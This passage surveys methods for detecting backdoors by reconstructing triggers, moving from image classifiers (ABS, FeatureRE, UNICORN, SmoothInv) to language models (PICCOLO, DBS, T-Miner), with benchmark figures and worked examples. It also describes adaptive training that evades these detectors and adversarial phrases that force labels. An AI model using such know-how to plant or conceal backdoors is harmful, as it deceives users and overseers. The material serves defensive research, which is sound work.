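Liu and colleagues tested ABS on source-specific triggers. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with ten triggers, each of which sent images of one class to the next class in the list. Testing a recovered trigger on images of other classes would not show whether it worked, so they gave ABS five additional images per label. ABS recovered triggers with a REASR of 100% for nine of the ten target labels, but reached only 17% for the trigger that turned horses into ships. In a clean network, the label "deer" also scored 100%, with a pattern that looked like antlers, so a perfect score did not distinguish a planted trigger from a natural one.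 The scores were also coarse, since 17% probably means one image out of six.

### Photo filters

A photo filter changes the whole image, and the change to each pixel depends on its original value. Liu and colleagues used two Instagram filters as triggers. Nashville makes a picture yellowish and increases its contrast, while Gotham turns it black and white with high contrast and a bluish tint. A rough counterpart in text is a trigger that consists of a writing style instead of particular words.

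The stamping formula x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ cannot describe such filters well. If the mask has the same value everywhere and the pattern is a single colour, the formula tints the image but also makes it paler. Two pixels that differed by 100 units of brightness then differ by only (1 − m) · 100, so contrast cannot increase. Covering the whole image also makes the mask norm large, which the search penalises.

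ABS replaces the stamp with a simple transformation. For each pixel it collects the original value and the largest, smallest and average values in a small window around it, an operation called pooling. The new value is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the search adjusts the weights. Writing the four numbers for a greyscale pixel as x, max, min and avg, the transformation is

x′ = a · x + b · max + c · min + d · avg.

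For example, if a = 2, d = −1 and the other weights are zero, a pixel of brightness 170 in a neighbourhood that averages 150 becomes 190, and one of 130 becomes 110. These weights increase the contrast of any image, although they change each pixel by a different amount. Liu and colleagues include the pooled values because many existing image filters use such statistics.

The search is otherwise the same as for patches, except that a reward for similarity between the original and transformed images replaces the penalty on mask size. Similarity is measured by SSIM, a score that runs from −1 to 1. Too strong a reward makes the search less effective. Increasing its weight to ten times the default lowered the average REASR from 98% to 25%, presumably because the search could then hardly change the image.

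On the networks with filter triggers, ABS achieved a REASR of 90% to 100%. Neural Cleanse identified the target label for only 17% to 33% of these networks, even with the full training set. The gap is large, although the two measures are not equivalent, which was also true of the comparison for patches. ABS still assumes that one layer of weighted sums can approximate the trigger, and Liu and colleagues leave more complicated transformations to future work.

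### Searching among features: FeatureRE

A more general approach is to look for what different triggers have in common inside the network. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduced FeatureRE, which does this. The lead author, Zhenting Wang of Rutgers University, is not the Wang who led the work on Neural Cleanse.

FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer. The first part, A, maps an image x to features a = A(x), and the second part, B, maps those features to a label. FeatureRE assumes that the trigger sets some of the features to nearly the same values in every image, and that these values make the network output the target label regardless of the other features.

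Suppose a layer has five features, and the trigger always sets the third to 9 and the fifth to 7. Adding the trigger to a clean image with features (2, 4, 0, 1, 3) changes them to (2, 4, 9, 1, 7), and adding it to another with (5, 0, 1, 6, 2) changes them to (5, 0, 9, 6, 7). The model gives both images the target label. The FeatureRE paper calls the set of all feature lists whose third and fifth entries are 9 and 7 the Trojan hyperplane. ABS looks for a single neuron that is enough to activate the backdoor, whereas FeatureRE can use a group of features that activate it together.

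The search has two unknowns. One is a feature mask m, which selects the features that carry the backdoor, and the other is a function F, which turns a clean image into a triggered one. F is itself a small neural network, so it can represent a patch, a filter or a distortion. For a suspected label yₜ, FeatureRE minimises

ℓ(yₜ, B((1 − m) · a + m · t)), where t is the average of m · A(F(x)) over the clean images,

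subject to three limits:

- F(x) must stay close to x, because attackers usually want triggered images to look normal.
- The selected features must vary little between triggered images, so that they lie near the hyperplane.
- The mask may cover only a small part of the features, 5% by default.

The expression inside B applies Neural Cleanse's stamping formula to features instead of pixels. On its own, it would allow feature values that no image produces. The average t prevents this because it comes from images that F has altered. The program updates F and m in turn, and reports a backdoor if inserting the recovered features succeeds on more than 80% of images. It tests each label separately, so it does not require most labels to be clean.

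Wang, Mei and colleagues tested the method with ten clean images per class. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 models that each of three methods correctly classified as backdoored or clean, with 20 models of each kind per attack. K-Arm is the patch search by Shen and colleagues. WaNet warps the image slightly, and the input-aware attack produces a different trigger for each image.

| Trigger | ABS | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
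|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Photo filter | 83% | 50% | 93% |
| WaNet | 78% | 73% | 93% |
| Input-aware | 58% | 55% | 95% |

K-Arm classified every model in the photo-filter test as clean, which gave it a score of 50%, but it made no mistakes on patches. FeatureRE averaged 93%, including two smaller tests with WaNet on MNIST and GTSRB. It also correctly classified 18 of 20 models in a test with source-specific triggers. Its algorithm goes through pairs of source and target labels for these triggers, so the amount of computation again becomes a problem for networks with many labels.

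The recovered mask can also guide a repair. Reversing the sign of the selected features lowered the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26% and left accuracy nearly unchanged. Because this repair acts directly on the features, F does not need to reproduce the attacker's trigger exactly.

An attacker who knows about FeatureRE can target its assumption that the backdoor features work independently of the other features. Wang, Mei and colleagues added a term to the training loss that discourages this independence, and detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The change also lowered clean accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36% and attack success from 99.98% to 93.67%. A buyer who knows what accuracy to expect might notice the drop in clean accuracy, but other buyers may not.

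### Learning where the trigger is a patch: UNICORN

A trigger that looks complicated in pixels may be simple in another description of the image. Suppose we describe each pixel by its brightness and hue instead of its red, green and blue values. Giving every pixel the same brownish hue makes a picture sepia. This changes the red, green and blue values differently in every picture, but it always sets the hue values to the same number, as stamping a fixed pattern over them would.

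Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, build on this idea. They write a triggered image as

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t),

where φ converts the image into another description, m and t are a mask and pattern in that description, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back into pixels. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the formula of Neural Cleanse. The defender does not know which description the attacker used, so the search has to learn φ along with the mask and pattern. UNICORN uses one neural network, P, for φ and another, Q, for its inverse.

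The search minimises the classification loss for the suspected label under four conditions:

- Converting an image with P and back with Q must almost reproduce it.
- The mask may cover only a limited part of the new description, 10% by default.
- The triggered image must look similar to the original, with an SSIM score above 0.85.
- The features that carry the backdoor must produce the target label even when the remaining features come from a different clean image.

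The last condition expresses the same assumption as FeatureRE's hyperplane. In experiments on one type of CIFAR-10 network, the recovered triggers had an average success rate of 94.25% with this condition and 64.56% without it. The condition also addresses the risk that the two neural networks, which can redraw the image, will find a general alteration that forces a label but is unrelated to the backdoor.

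Across eight attacks and nine network designs, the recovered triggers succeeded on an average of 95.60% of images not used in the search. In a comparison on one CIFAR-10 network design, Neural Cleanse's triggers reached 90% to 92% for attacks that add a fixed pattern of pixels, but only 64% to 74% for attacks that use photo filters and 62% for WaNet. UNICORN's triggers reached at least 94% for all of these attacks.

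The detection results are more informative than these success rates. With 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks per group, Neural Cleanse classified 95% correctly for pixel patterns, 52.5% for filters and 67.5% for WaNet, while UNICORN classified 95%, 97.5% and 92.5% correctly. UNICORN therefore matched Neural Cleanse on pixel patterns, the triggers Neural Cleanse was designed for, and did better on the other two. The paper does not compare UNICORN with FeatureRE. In separate tests, each detected 18 of 20 WaNet networks and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean ones. UNICORN detected all 20 networks with filters and FeatureRE detected 18, a difference too small to show that one is better.

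Cheng and colleagues similarly concluded in *BEAGLE* that an inversion method tuned to one kind of attack can miss another. K-Arm's results for patches and filters are an extreme case of this. A negative result from such a method is evidence only against the kinds of trigger it can represent, and a defender does not know in advance which kind to look for. FeatureRE and UNICORN can represent more kinds, but they still require the triggered image to resemble the original, and they assume that the backdoor features are separate from the other features.

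### One image and a smoothed classifier: SmoothInv

FeatureRE and UNICORN both used ten clean images per class, and FeatureRE's accuracy fell markedly with fewer. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) reduces this to one image with a method called SmoothInv. SmoothInv is designed for patches, so it still assumes a fixed pattern.

With only one image, an ordinary gradient search tends to produce noise that fools the network on that image but is unrelated to the trigger. Earlier research had found that in networks trained to resist such noise, changing an image to raise a label's score makes recognisable features of that class appear. In a backdoored network, the trigger has become one of the target class's features, so Sun and Kolter expected it to appear in the same way.

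A backdoored network does not normally have this resistance, but averaging its answers over many noisy copies of an image provides some. SmoothInv computes

G(x) = (1/N) · Σ f(T(x + δᵢ)),

where f returns the network's label scores, each δᵢ is a fresh sample of random noise and N is 40. T is either a program that removes noise from the image or a step that leaves it unchanged. Noise that fools the network on one exact image tends to fail when random noise is added to it, while a visible patch survives. Sun and Kolter confirmed that the planted triggers still worked on the smoothed network at moderate noise levels.

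The search then looks for a change p to the image that minimises

−log G(x + p)ₜ, with ‖p‖₂ ≤ ε,

where G(x + p)ₜ is the smoothed score for the suspected label t. The limit ε applies to the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The search starts with p at zero and takes about 400 steps. There is no mask and no penalty term, so the defender does not have to balance the trigger's size against its success rate, as Neural Cleanse does with λ.

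SmoothInv sets the same limit ε on the size of the change for every label, so the size cannot reveal the target label. Instead, it adds the change found on one image to other clean images. A change found for the target label also makes the classifier assign that label to the other images, while a change found for a clean label rarely does. This resembles the REASR test in ABS. On backdoored ImageNet classifiers, the recovered triggers had success rates close to 100% and looked much like the planted ones.

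The single image must be one on which the backdoor works. If the trigger affects only stop signs, a search that starts from a picture of another sign will not find it. A defender who suspects a source-specific trigger therefore still needs an image of each possible source class.

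## Searching over words instead of pixels

Every search described so far moves in small steps. A pixel's brightness can change from 150 to 151, and the gradient shows whether the change helps. Words don't allow such small steps, because nothing a person could type lies halfway between "film" and "spoon". Two methods from 2022, PICCOLO and dynamic bound-scaling, make gradients usable again by searching over weighted mixtures of words. They then have to convert the mixture into real words, and most of the difficulty with text arises in that conversion.

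### Tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. In an example from *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), the tokenizer splits "judgements" into one token for "judgement" and another for "s". The numbers are only labels, so token 2127 is not a slight variation of token 2126, which is "way".

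The model uses each number to look up a row in a table. This row is the token's embedding, a list of 768 numbers in BERT. Tokens with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The rest of the calculation resembles that of an image classifier. The embeddings pass through a transformer, a type of network that combines each token with its context, and a final part turns the result into label scores. BERT also places a special token in front of the text, and many classifiers use only the transformer's output for that token, which serves as a summary of the text.

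Every step after the embedding table is differentiable, but the lookup itself is not. A program can read row 2126 or row 2127, not a point between them.

Trying every trigger is also impractical. A vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens allows 30,000³ = 2.7 × 10¹³ three-token triggers. Testing a million per second would take 312 days, and each test requires running the model on several sentences. Vocabularies have since grown. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts them at up to 150,000 tokens, which allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers.

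Neural Cleanse works on 32 by 32 images, which have 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of pixels, far more than the number of candidates here. It can search them because its continuous mask provides a gradient to follow. A search over text needs a gradient too, and getting one is a bigger obstacle than the number of candidates.

### Embeddings that match no word

The simplest remedy is to skip the table and optimise the 768 numbers of an embedding directly. Liu, Shen and colleagues describe such a search on a sentiment classifier whose trigger was the word "immensity". It found an embedding that changed the label of all 20 sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", changed the label of only 25%.

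The embeddings of real tokens are isolated points in a very large space, and the model trains only on these points. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the model's behaviour away from them as largely undefined. Image classifiers can also behave oddly on unfamiliar inputs, but a strange patch of pixels that forces a label is still an image that an attacker could submit. An attacker could not do the same with an embedding that belongs to no token, because there is no text that produces it.

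### How a mixture goes wrong

A relaxation restricts the search to weighted averages of real embeddings. If e₁, e₂, … are the embeddings in the vocabulary, the unknown token becomes

α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + …, where no weight α is negative and the weights add up to 1.

The weights can change smoothly, so the search can use gradients. A real token is the special case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

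A made-up language with three words, each with an embedding of two numbers, illustrates the danger. Suppose the strength of the backdoor's response to an embedding equals the smaller of its two numbers.

| Input | Embedding | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 |
| C, the true trigger | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 |
| Half A, half B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

C is the only real word that works, but an equal mixture of A and B scores higher, so the search selects the mixture. Rounding it to the word with the largest weight gives A or B, both of which score 0.

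More searching would not help. With weights a, b and c, the mixture is (a + 0.45c, b + 0.45c). Its two numbers sum to 1 − 0.1c, so the smaller one is at most 0.5 − 0.05c. Any weight on C therefore lowers the best possible score. A search that starts with equal weights on all three words scores 0.483, and it raises that score by moving weight away from C, the right answer.

The same effect can cause false alarms, because a mixture may force a label in a clean model even though no real word does. When Shen and colleagues optimised mixtures without any safeguard, the loss became extremely small for both clean and backdoored models.

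### Why the mask has no counterpart

Neural Cleanse stamps a patch over existing pixels, whereas a text trigger usually adds tokens and shifts the later ones. The transformer receives each token's position together with its embedding, so moving the same words changes the input. An attacker can make the position part of the trigger. Some triggers in TrojAI's sentiment models worked only in a particular half of the text, and some of its question-answering models responded to a trigger only inside the question.

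PICCOLO deals with this by running its search twice, once with the unknown word at the beginning of the text and once with it at the end. The exact position seems to matter little. On 480 TrojAI sentiment models, this version classified 91% correctly, compared with 90% for random positions in the first and last quarters and 89% for random positions in the two halves.

Words also can't be blended. A mask value of 0.25 makes a pixel a quarter pattern and three quarters original, but a sentence can't contain a quarter of a word. The penalty on mask size fails for a related reason. It works on images because the mask can fade gradually, but a trigger's length changes only in whole tokens, which leaves no gradient to follow. The defender can't start with a long trigger, as a patch search can start with a large patch, because an optimiser with enough words can make even a clean model classify almost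 any review as positive.

Both text methods therefore fix the length of what they search for, so they cannot use the sign Neural Cleanse relies on, an unusually small trigger for one label. Even if the sizes differed, the anomaly index could not work on a sentiment classifier with two labels. The median of two values lies midway between them, so both are equally far from it, and that distance is also the MAD. Each label's index is then 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, whatever the values are.

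### PICCOLO: whole words and partial triggers

The trigger "immensity" consists of three tokens, "im", "men" and "sity". Liu, Shen and colleagues first tried to recover it with GBDA, an existing method that creates adversarial text from mixtures of tokens. When GBDA searched for three tokens in a row, its top candidates in every position were the same three fragments, "im", "van" and "duty". No combination of the top candidates worked on more than 70% of sentences, while the real trigger worked on all of them. GBDA adjusts each token separately, so the search doesn't require the tokens to form a word.

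PICCOLO searches over whole words instead:

1. It represents the unknown word by a vector x, with one weight for each of 7,000 common words. A matrix W turns words into tokens, and the embedding table E turns tokens into embeddings, so the model receives x · W · E. For a known word, x has a single 1 and the product gives the same embeddings as the lookup. For an unknown word, raising the weight of "immensity" raises all three of its tokens together.
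2. For each label, it inserts the unknown word into clean sentences and adjusts x until the model outputs that label.
3. It takes the ten words with the largest weights from each of its two word vectors, or twenty for GPT models, and tests the real words singly and in pairs. If any of them succeeds on more than 90% of the sentences, PICCOLO reports a backdoor.
4. If none does, it checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of one of these words.

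The weights in step 2 use the same tanh formula as the Neural Cleanse program, which keeps each weight between 0 and 1. PICCOLO runs for 100 rounds and rescales the weights to add up to 1 only once every 30 rounds. Liu, Shen and colleagues found that rescaling every round kept the real trigger words from standing out. The loss also penalises having several large weights at once. If the defender has a clean model for the same task, the loss penalises words that also mislead that model.

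Step 4 is for triggers that the search only partly recovers. One TrojAI model had the seven-word trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair from it worked well, but the three words "discern belief commentator" did. The search ranked "commentator" only 330th, and the top 330 words form about 5.9 million sets of three, not counting different orders.

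The search had ranked "belief" first, however, and PICCOLO tests such a word in two ways. It trains a simple linear classifier to tell, from the model's summary of a text, whether the text contains "belief". This gives one weight θᵢ for each number in the summary. PICCOLO then changes one number of the summary at a time, setting it to five values across its normal range, and records how far the suspected label's score moves relative to the original label's. The size of that movement is the number's importance Iᵢ. The final score is

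θ₁I₁ + θ₂I₂ + …,

and a score above 170 counts as a backdoor. For instance, if the weights for "belief" were (5, 0, 1), importances of (4, 3, 0) would give 20, but importances of (0, 3, 4) would give only 4. A high score means that the numbers that reveal the word's presence are also the ones that decide the label. In the model with the seven-word trigger, "belief" scored 193. The most likely word in a clean model, "ignite", scored 119.

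The second measurement is close to ABS's neuron stimulation, which also measures how the labels change as one activation varies. The first is based on a separate experiment. For each of 500 random words, Liu, Shen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on BERT's summaries of Amazon reviews, half of which had the word inserted. The classifiers detected the word's presence with an average accuracy above 90%. The summary therefore seems to record most words, and poisoned training rewards the model for using that information about the trigger.

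The importance measures how far a number can move the label's score, but not in which direction, so a word that pushes the model away from the suspected label could also score highly. Another weakness is that the threshold of 170 is empirical. Even so, removing step 4 lowered accuracy on the 480 sentiment models from 91% to 77%, mostly because PICCOLO then missed backdoors.

### What PICCOLO could and could not find

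Liu, Shen and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored. They compared it with GBDA and with T-Miner, which trains a text generator to alter sentences until the model's output changes. The table shows the share of models that each method classified correctly; guessing would score about 50%. "Round 5" and "round 6" are the test sets of two TrojAI competitions.

| Models | PICCOLO | GBDA | T-Miner |
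|---|---|---|---|
| Round 5, DistilBERT | 88.5% | 69.4% | 57% |
| Round 5, BERT | 87.3% | 76.4% | 58% |
| Round 5, GPT | 85.8% | 76.1% | 56% |
| Round 6, DistilBERT | 91.7% | 64.6% | 53% |
| Round 6, GPT | 89.6% | 75.0% | 51% |
| Older recurrent networks, from T-Miner's authors' test design | 94.2% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

T-Miner is slow, so each of its TrojAI figures comes from a random sample of 100 models. It did well on the small recurrent networks its developers designed it for, but did little better than guessing on transformers.

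Long triggers were the hardest to detect. In round 5, PICCOLO detected 96% of the models with single-character triggers, 83% of those with single words and 68% of those with phrases or sentences. It missed most of the models whose trigger was one particular 31-word sentence. In round 6, where the phrases were random words, it detected 84%.

The dictionary also limits a word search, whereas a pixel search can represent every possible colour. When the experimenters chose trigger words outside PICCOLO's 7,000-word dictionary, it detected only 53% to 58% of the backdoored models. A dictionary that included those words raised the detection rate to between 83% and 87%, but the experimenters' graphics card could not hold more than 21,000 words.

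PICCOLO also detected backdoors that respond to a way of writing rather than fixed words. In the Hidden Killer attack, a program rewrites sentences into a particular structure. For example, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The Combination Lock attack replaces words with near-synonyms. For both attacks, PICCOLO classified at least 90% of the models correctly on every data set tested.

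These results may not extend to every style, because Hidden Killer changed the vocabulary along with the structure. In one training set, "when you" appeared 3 times in the clean sentences and 120 times in the poisoned ones, so the model could learn the phrase and PICCOLO could recover it. A style that added no such phrases would be a stricter test.

### Dynamic bound-scaling: making the mixture choose

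PICCOLO allows an imprecise mixture during the search and checks the highest-weighted words afterwards. Dynamic bound-scaling, or DBS, is designed to narrow the mixture to single tokens during the search. It searches for ten tokens at once, each of which can be any of the 30,522 in BERT's vocabulary.

Each token j has an adjustable number wⱼ, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into weights:

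αⱼ = exp(wⱼ/λ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ/λ).

The temperature λ controls how evenly the weight is spread. Suppose that, in the three-word language, w is 1 for A, 0 for B and so low for C that its weight is negligible. The backdoor's strength is then simply the weight of B:

| Temperature | Weight of A | Weight of B | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.12 |
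| 0.25 | 98% | 2% | 0.02 |

As the temperature falls, the mixture turns into A and stops working. A search that had settled on C would keep its score of 0.45.

Starting at a low temperature would not work, because the loss then has many steep local minima and the search stays near whichever token it reaches first. DBS starts high and adjusts as it goes:

1. It optimises the numbers w for a while and checks the loss.
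2. If the loss is below a set bound, it halves the temperature and continues from the same place.
3. If the loss is above the bound, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to every w.
4. It saves a trigger only if every position has settled on one token and the loss is still below the bound.

One failed check undoes more than two successful ones, so the search can leave a bad region quickly. In most optimisation problems, nobody can tell whether a low point is the lowest. Here, the attacker trained the model until the trigger produced a very small loss, so the defender knows that a result with a large loss is not the planted trigger.

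Shen and colleagues go further and state that the true trigger remains a global optimum at every temperature. The three-word language is a counterexample. If A and B have equal values of w, softmax gives them equal weights at any temperature, and their mixture still beats C. The trigger's own loss does stay the same at every temperature, because a single token with all the weight always has the same embedding. Lowering the temperature makes mixtures harder to maintain, because a small difference in w then shifts more of the weight towards one token. This is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the search ends at the planted words.

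Lowering the temperature and backing off both improved detection accuracy in experiments on 40 models for each of three tasks. The full method's accuracy was 92.5% to 97.5%. Without lowering the temperature, it was 60% to 62.5%, mostly because of false alarms. Without backing off, it was 85% to 90%, because the search got stuck and missed more backdoors.

### DBS against four baselines

Since the trigger length is fixed, DBS classifies a model as backdoored if its lowest loss over all labels is below a threshold. Shen and colleagues chose the threshold for each task using a quarter of the TrojAI training models, knowing which ones were backdoored.

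The comparison tested DBS against four other methods (UAT, ASCC, a genetic algorithm and T-Miner) on about 1,550 models. UAT uses the gradient to estimate which token would help most and switches directly to it, so it always works with real tokens. ASCC optimises mixtures of tokens and penalises spreading the weight across them. The genetic algorithm mutates and selects candidate triggers. The table shows accuracy on the test sets. The figures for the genetic algorithm and T-Miner come from smaller samples.

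| Task | DBS | UAT | ASCC | Genetic algorithm | T-Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.4% | 85.4% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 52.0% |
| Marking names of people, places and so on | 91.6% | 89.7% | 68.6% | 63.8% | Not tested |
| Question answering | 90.5% | 78.3% | 69.5% | 66.7% | Not tested |

ASCC, which also relaxes the problem, did worse than UAT on every task. Relaxing the problem is therefore not an advantage by itself, and DBS's gain seems to come from how it controls the relaxation. On the task of marking names, UAT was less than two percentage points behind DBS.

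PICCOLO classified 91% of the same 480 sentiment models correctly. Both methods come from the same research group, and Guangyu Shen and Yingqi Liu are joint first authors of both papers. DBS took about 200 seconds per sentiment model and PICCOLO took between 280 and 510, though the times may come from different machines.

DBS reached 95% against Hidden Killer and 100% against Combination Lock, on 40 models each. It reached 87.5% against SOS, an attack that trains the model to respond only if every word of the trigger is present. For SOS, the experimenters used a loss threshold of 1 instead of 0.3. A defender would not know which attack to expect, and so could not choose the threshold this way.

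An attacker can also undermine the assumption that the trigger has a very small loss, by training the model to stop lowering that loss once it is low enough. At a moderate setting, DBS still classified 80% to 85% of the models correctly, and the attack success rate fell to between 79% and 85%. At a stronger setting, detection accuracy fell to between 55% and 65%, but the trigger worked only about half the time.

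Shen and colleagues also used the recovered triggers to repair 60 backdoored models with Neural Cleanse's unlearning procedure. The planted triggers' success rate fell from above 95% to between 3% and 9%, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. They do not report what retraining on clean text alone would have achieved. In two of the image networks repaired with Neural Cleanse, retraining on clean images alone produced most or all of the drop in the trigger's success rate.

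### Which parts of the image methods survive

The main loop of Neural Cleanse carries over almost unchanged. Both text methods take each label in turn and look for one trigger z that sends all the clean sentences to that label. In DBS, the quantity to minimise is the average of

ℓ(t, f(x ⊕ z))

over the clean sentences x, where ⊕ means inserting the trigger into the text. This is the first term of Neural Cleanse's formula, with insertion in place of stamping. Source-specific triggers again require a search for each pair of labels. For the models that mark names, DBS shortens this by giving every pair 20 rounds and continuing with the best two.

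ABS's test of a recovered trigger on new inputs also carries over to text. PICCOLO's version replaces the mixture with real words, so it also shows whether the trigger still works after the rounding that made the mixture of A and B fail. Liu, Shen and colleagues do not say that they set sentences aside for this test, so a careful defender would add new ones.

Neural Cleanse can judge a network by comparing its labels with one another. PICCOLO and DBS instead use thresholds for a score or a loss, and the right values depend on how clean models of that kind behave. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, object that a defender who has a clean model for the task could simply use it. This objection is strongest for a defender with one model and one task. A company that scans many models could reasonably keep a collection of clean ones for reference. Reese and colleagues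 found in TrojAI that the overall technique could stay much the same across domains, but that adapting it took the teams significant work.

### How later work rates the two methods

Two years after PICCOLO and DBS were published, *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) described them as state of the art among methods that reconstruct triggers. It used the released code for both to test how robust backdoor detection is.

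Li, Yang and colleagues are harsher, writing in both of their papers that none of the earlier methods has been shown to recover the planted trigger. They propose a rival method that adds real tokens one at a time, without any relaxation. Their criticism fits DBS, whose paper shows the loss reaching the planted trigger in one example but does not report how often this happens. It is less fair to PICCOLO, which was not designed to recover the exact trigger. In 21 of 24 backdoored models from TrojAI's sixth round, at least one word of the trigger was among PICCOLO's top 20, compared with six models for GBDA and none for T-Miner. One correct word can be enough to flag a model, but a defender who wants to filter incoming text for the trigger needs the rest of the phrase.

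Li, Yang and colleagues also point out that ordinary words can force a label even when a model has no backdoor. Shen and colleagues mention the problem only in an appendix, where they explain that they used a clean model in their sentiment search to keep the recovered words neutral.

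## Words that already point to a label

Adding the word "terrible" to a film review makes a sentiment classifier more likely to label it negative, even if the classifier has no backdoor. This undermines the second premise of Neural Cleanse, that a small change can force a label only if the model has a backdoor. Clean image networks also have natural triggers, but these are patches that a defender has to search for. Words that favour one sentiment are easier to find, since any thesaurus lists hundreds of them.

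For *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues measured this effect in two copies of Flan-T5-small, a small language model from Google that they had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. One copy was clean. In the other, the phrase "Tell me seriously" forced the answer "positive". For a phrase z and a target label t, they computed

M(z) = average of (score of the correct label − score of t)

over clean reviews of the other class with z added. M is 1 if the model remains certain of the correct label and −1 if it becomes certain of t.

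In the clean copy, adding "awful" to positive reviews lowered M for the label "negative" to 0.08, so one word almost outweighed the rest of the review. The phrase "infectious thoroughly incontournable" ("incontournable" is French for "unmissable") lowered M for "positive" to −0.997. In the backdoored copy, the planted phrase reached only −0.988, and 1,891 other three-token phrases ranked ahead of it.

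### Why counting tokens does not help

The size test would still work poorly if a defender found the shortest phrase that forces each label, because an outlier test is badly suited to small whole numbers like these lengths. Suppose the shortest phrases for seven topics have 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 tokens. The median is 3 and the MAD is 1, so the label with the one-token phrase has an anomaly index of 2 / 1.4826, or about 1.3. The test doesn't flag this label, although no phrase could be shorter.

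If the lengths are 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3, the MAD is zero, so calculating the index requires dividing by zero. With only two labels, both always have the same index.

Comparing the strength of phrases of equal length doesn't solve the problem either. In the backdoored copy of Flan-T5-small, the strongest single word was "bland" for "negative" (M = 0.064) and "Effective" for "positive", the real target (M = 0.241). A defender who chose the label with the stronger word would pick the wrong one. The gap between the two labels was also larger in the clean copy (0.222) than in the backdoored one (0.177).

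### Short phrases that fool clean models

Excluding sentiment words does not restore the premise. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched clean models for short phrases that force a label on any input, using a dictionary of sentiment words to exclude obvious answers such as "amazing". Their search method, UAT, is one of the baselines in the tests of DBS.

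The search still found "zoning tapping fiennes". Placed before positive reviews, this phrase lowered a sentiment model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. On negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer phrases lowered accuracy more. On positive reviews, one word reduced it to 46% and ten words to 13%.

The effect was even stronger in models that judge whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence did follow, adding "nobody" to the start of it made one model label 99.43% of the pairs as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues traced this to the training data, where "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with the contradiction label. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked", which also had strong associations, reduced the same model's accuracy on those pairs to below 4%. An attacker could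 therefore find such triggers by counting words in the data.

The phrases rarely forced the opposite answer, that the second sentence follows from the first. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models give this answer when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed phrase cannot share words with every sentence. A clean model can therefore have one label that a single word forces and another that hardly any phrase forces. Neural Cleanse treats this kind of imbalance as evidence of a backdoor.

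The phrases also worked on models other than those used to find them, so one possible test is to try a phrase on a separately trained clean model. If it forces the label there too, it probably reflects the data or the language, whereas a planted trigger should have little effect. But this test requires a clean model for the same task. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports phrases of this kind that look natural to human readers, so judging a phrase by its wording is less reliable.

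Reese and colleagues also say that there is little research on natural Trojans in language models, and that natural Trojans are generally harder to detect than planted ones.

Their experiments examined only planted triggers, so they do not test this last claim. In one experiment, they compared a clean copy of Google's Gemma-2 model with two backdoored copies, one triggered by "thick" and the other by "seriously". They measured attention, the weight a transformer gives one token when it processes another. Each trigger received more attention in its own backdoored copy than in the other two models. The experiment used only five prompts per trigger and did not test whether natural triggers also attract unusual attention.

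Wallace and colleagues' results suggest that natural triggers are easy to find when the defender has a fixed list of labels to try. Telling them apart from planted triggers is harder.

### Comparing a phrase with ordinary text

One way to distinguish a backdoor trigger from a phrase that naturally points to a label is to compare how the model represents them internally. *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach because clean text models have universal phrases too, so a high success rate is not enough evidence of a backdoor. T-Miner first collects phrases that change the label of at least 60% of a set of nonsense texts. It then compares their activations in the last hidden layer with those of random phrases that the model already assigns to the target label. If the activations of any collected phrase lie far from the clusters that the activations form, T-Miner reports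 a backdoor.

T-Miner assumes that a natural trigger, unlike a planted one, will resemble other text of the target class. In the main test, which used triggers of one to four words, T-Miner detected all 240 backdoored models and flagged three of 240 clean ones. Its poor results on TrojAI's larger transformers could come from either its text generator or its outlier test.

Li and colleagues, in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, use a similar comparison to guide the search itself. They give each candidate phrase z the score

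L(z) = M(z) + λ · K(z), where K(z) = average of cos(φ(x), φ(z)) over clean texts x of the target class.

The search minimizes the score. Here φ(x) is the list of activations in one inner layer when the model reads the text x followed by the question about its sentiment, and φ(z) is the list for the phrase z alone. The cosine of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so a phrase that resembles clean texts of the target class gets a higher score. The main experiments set λ to 40.

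Suppose the target label is "positive" and the defender has three clean positive reviews. With invented values, one step of the search might look like this:

| Word | Cosines with the three reviews | K | M | L = M + 40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
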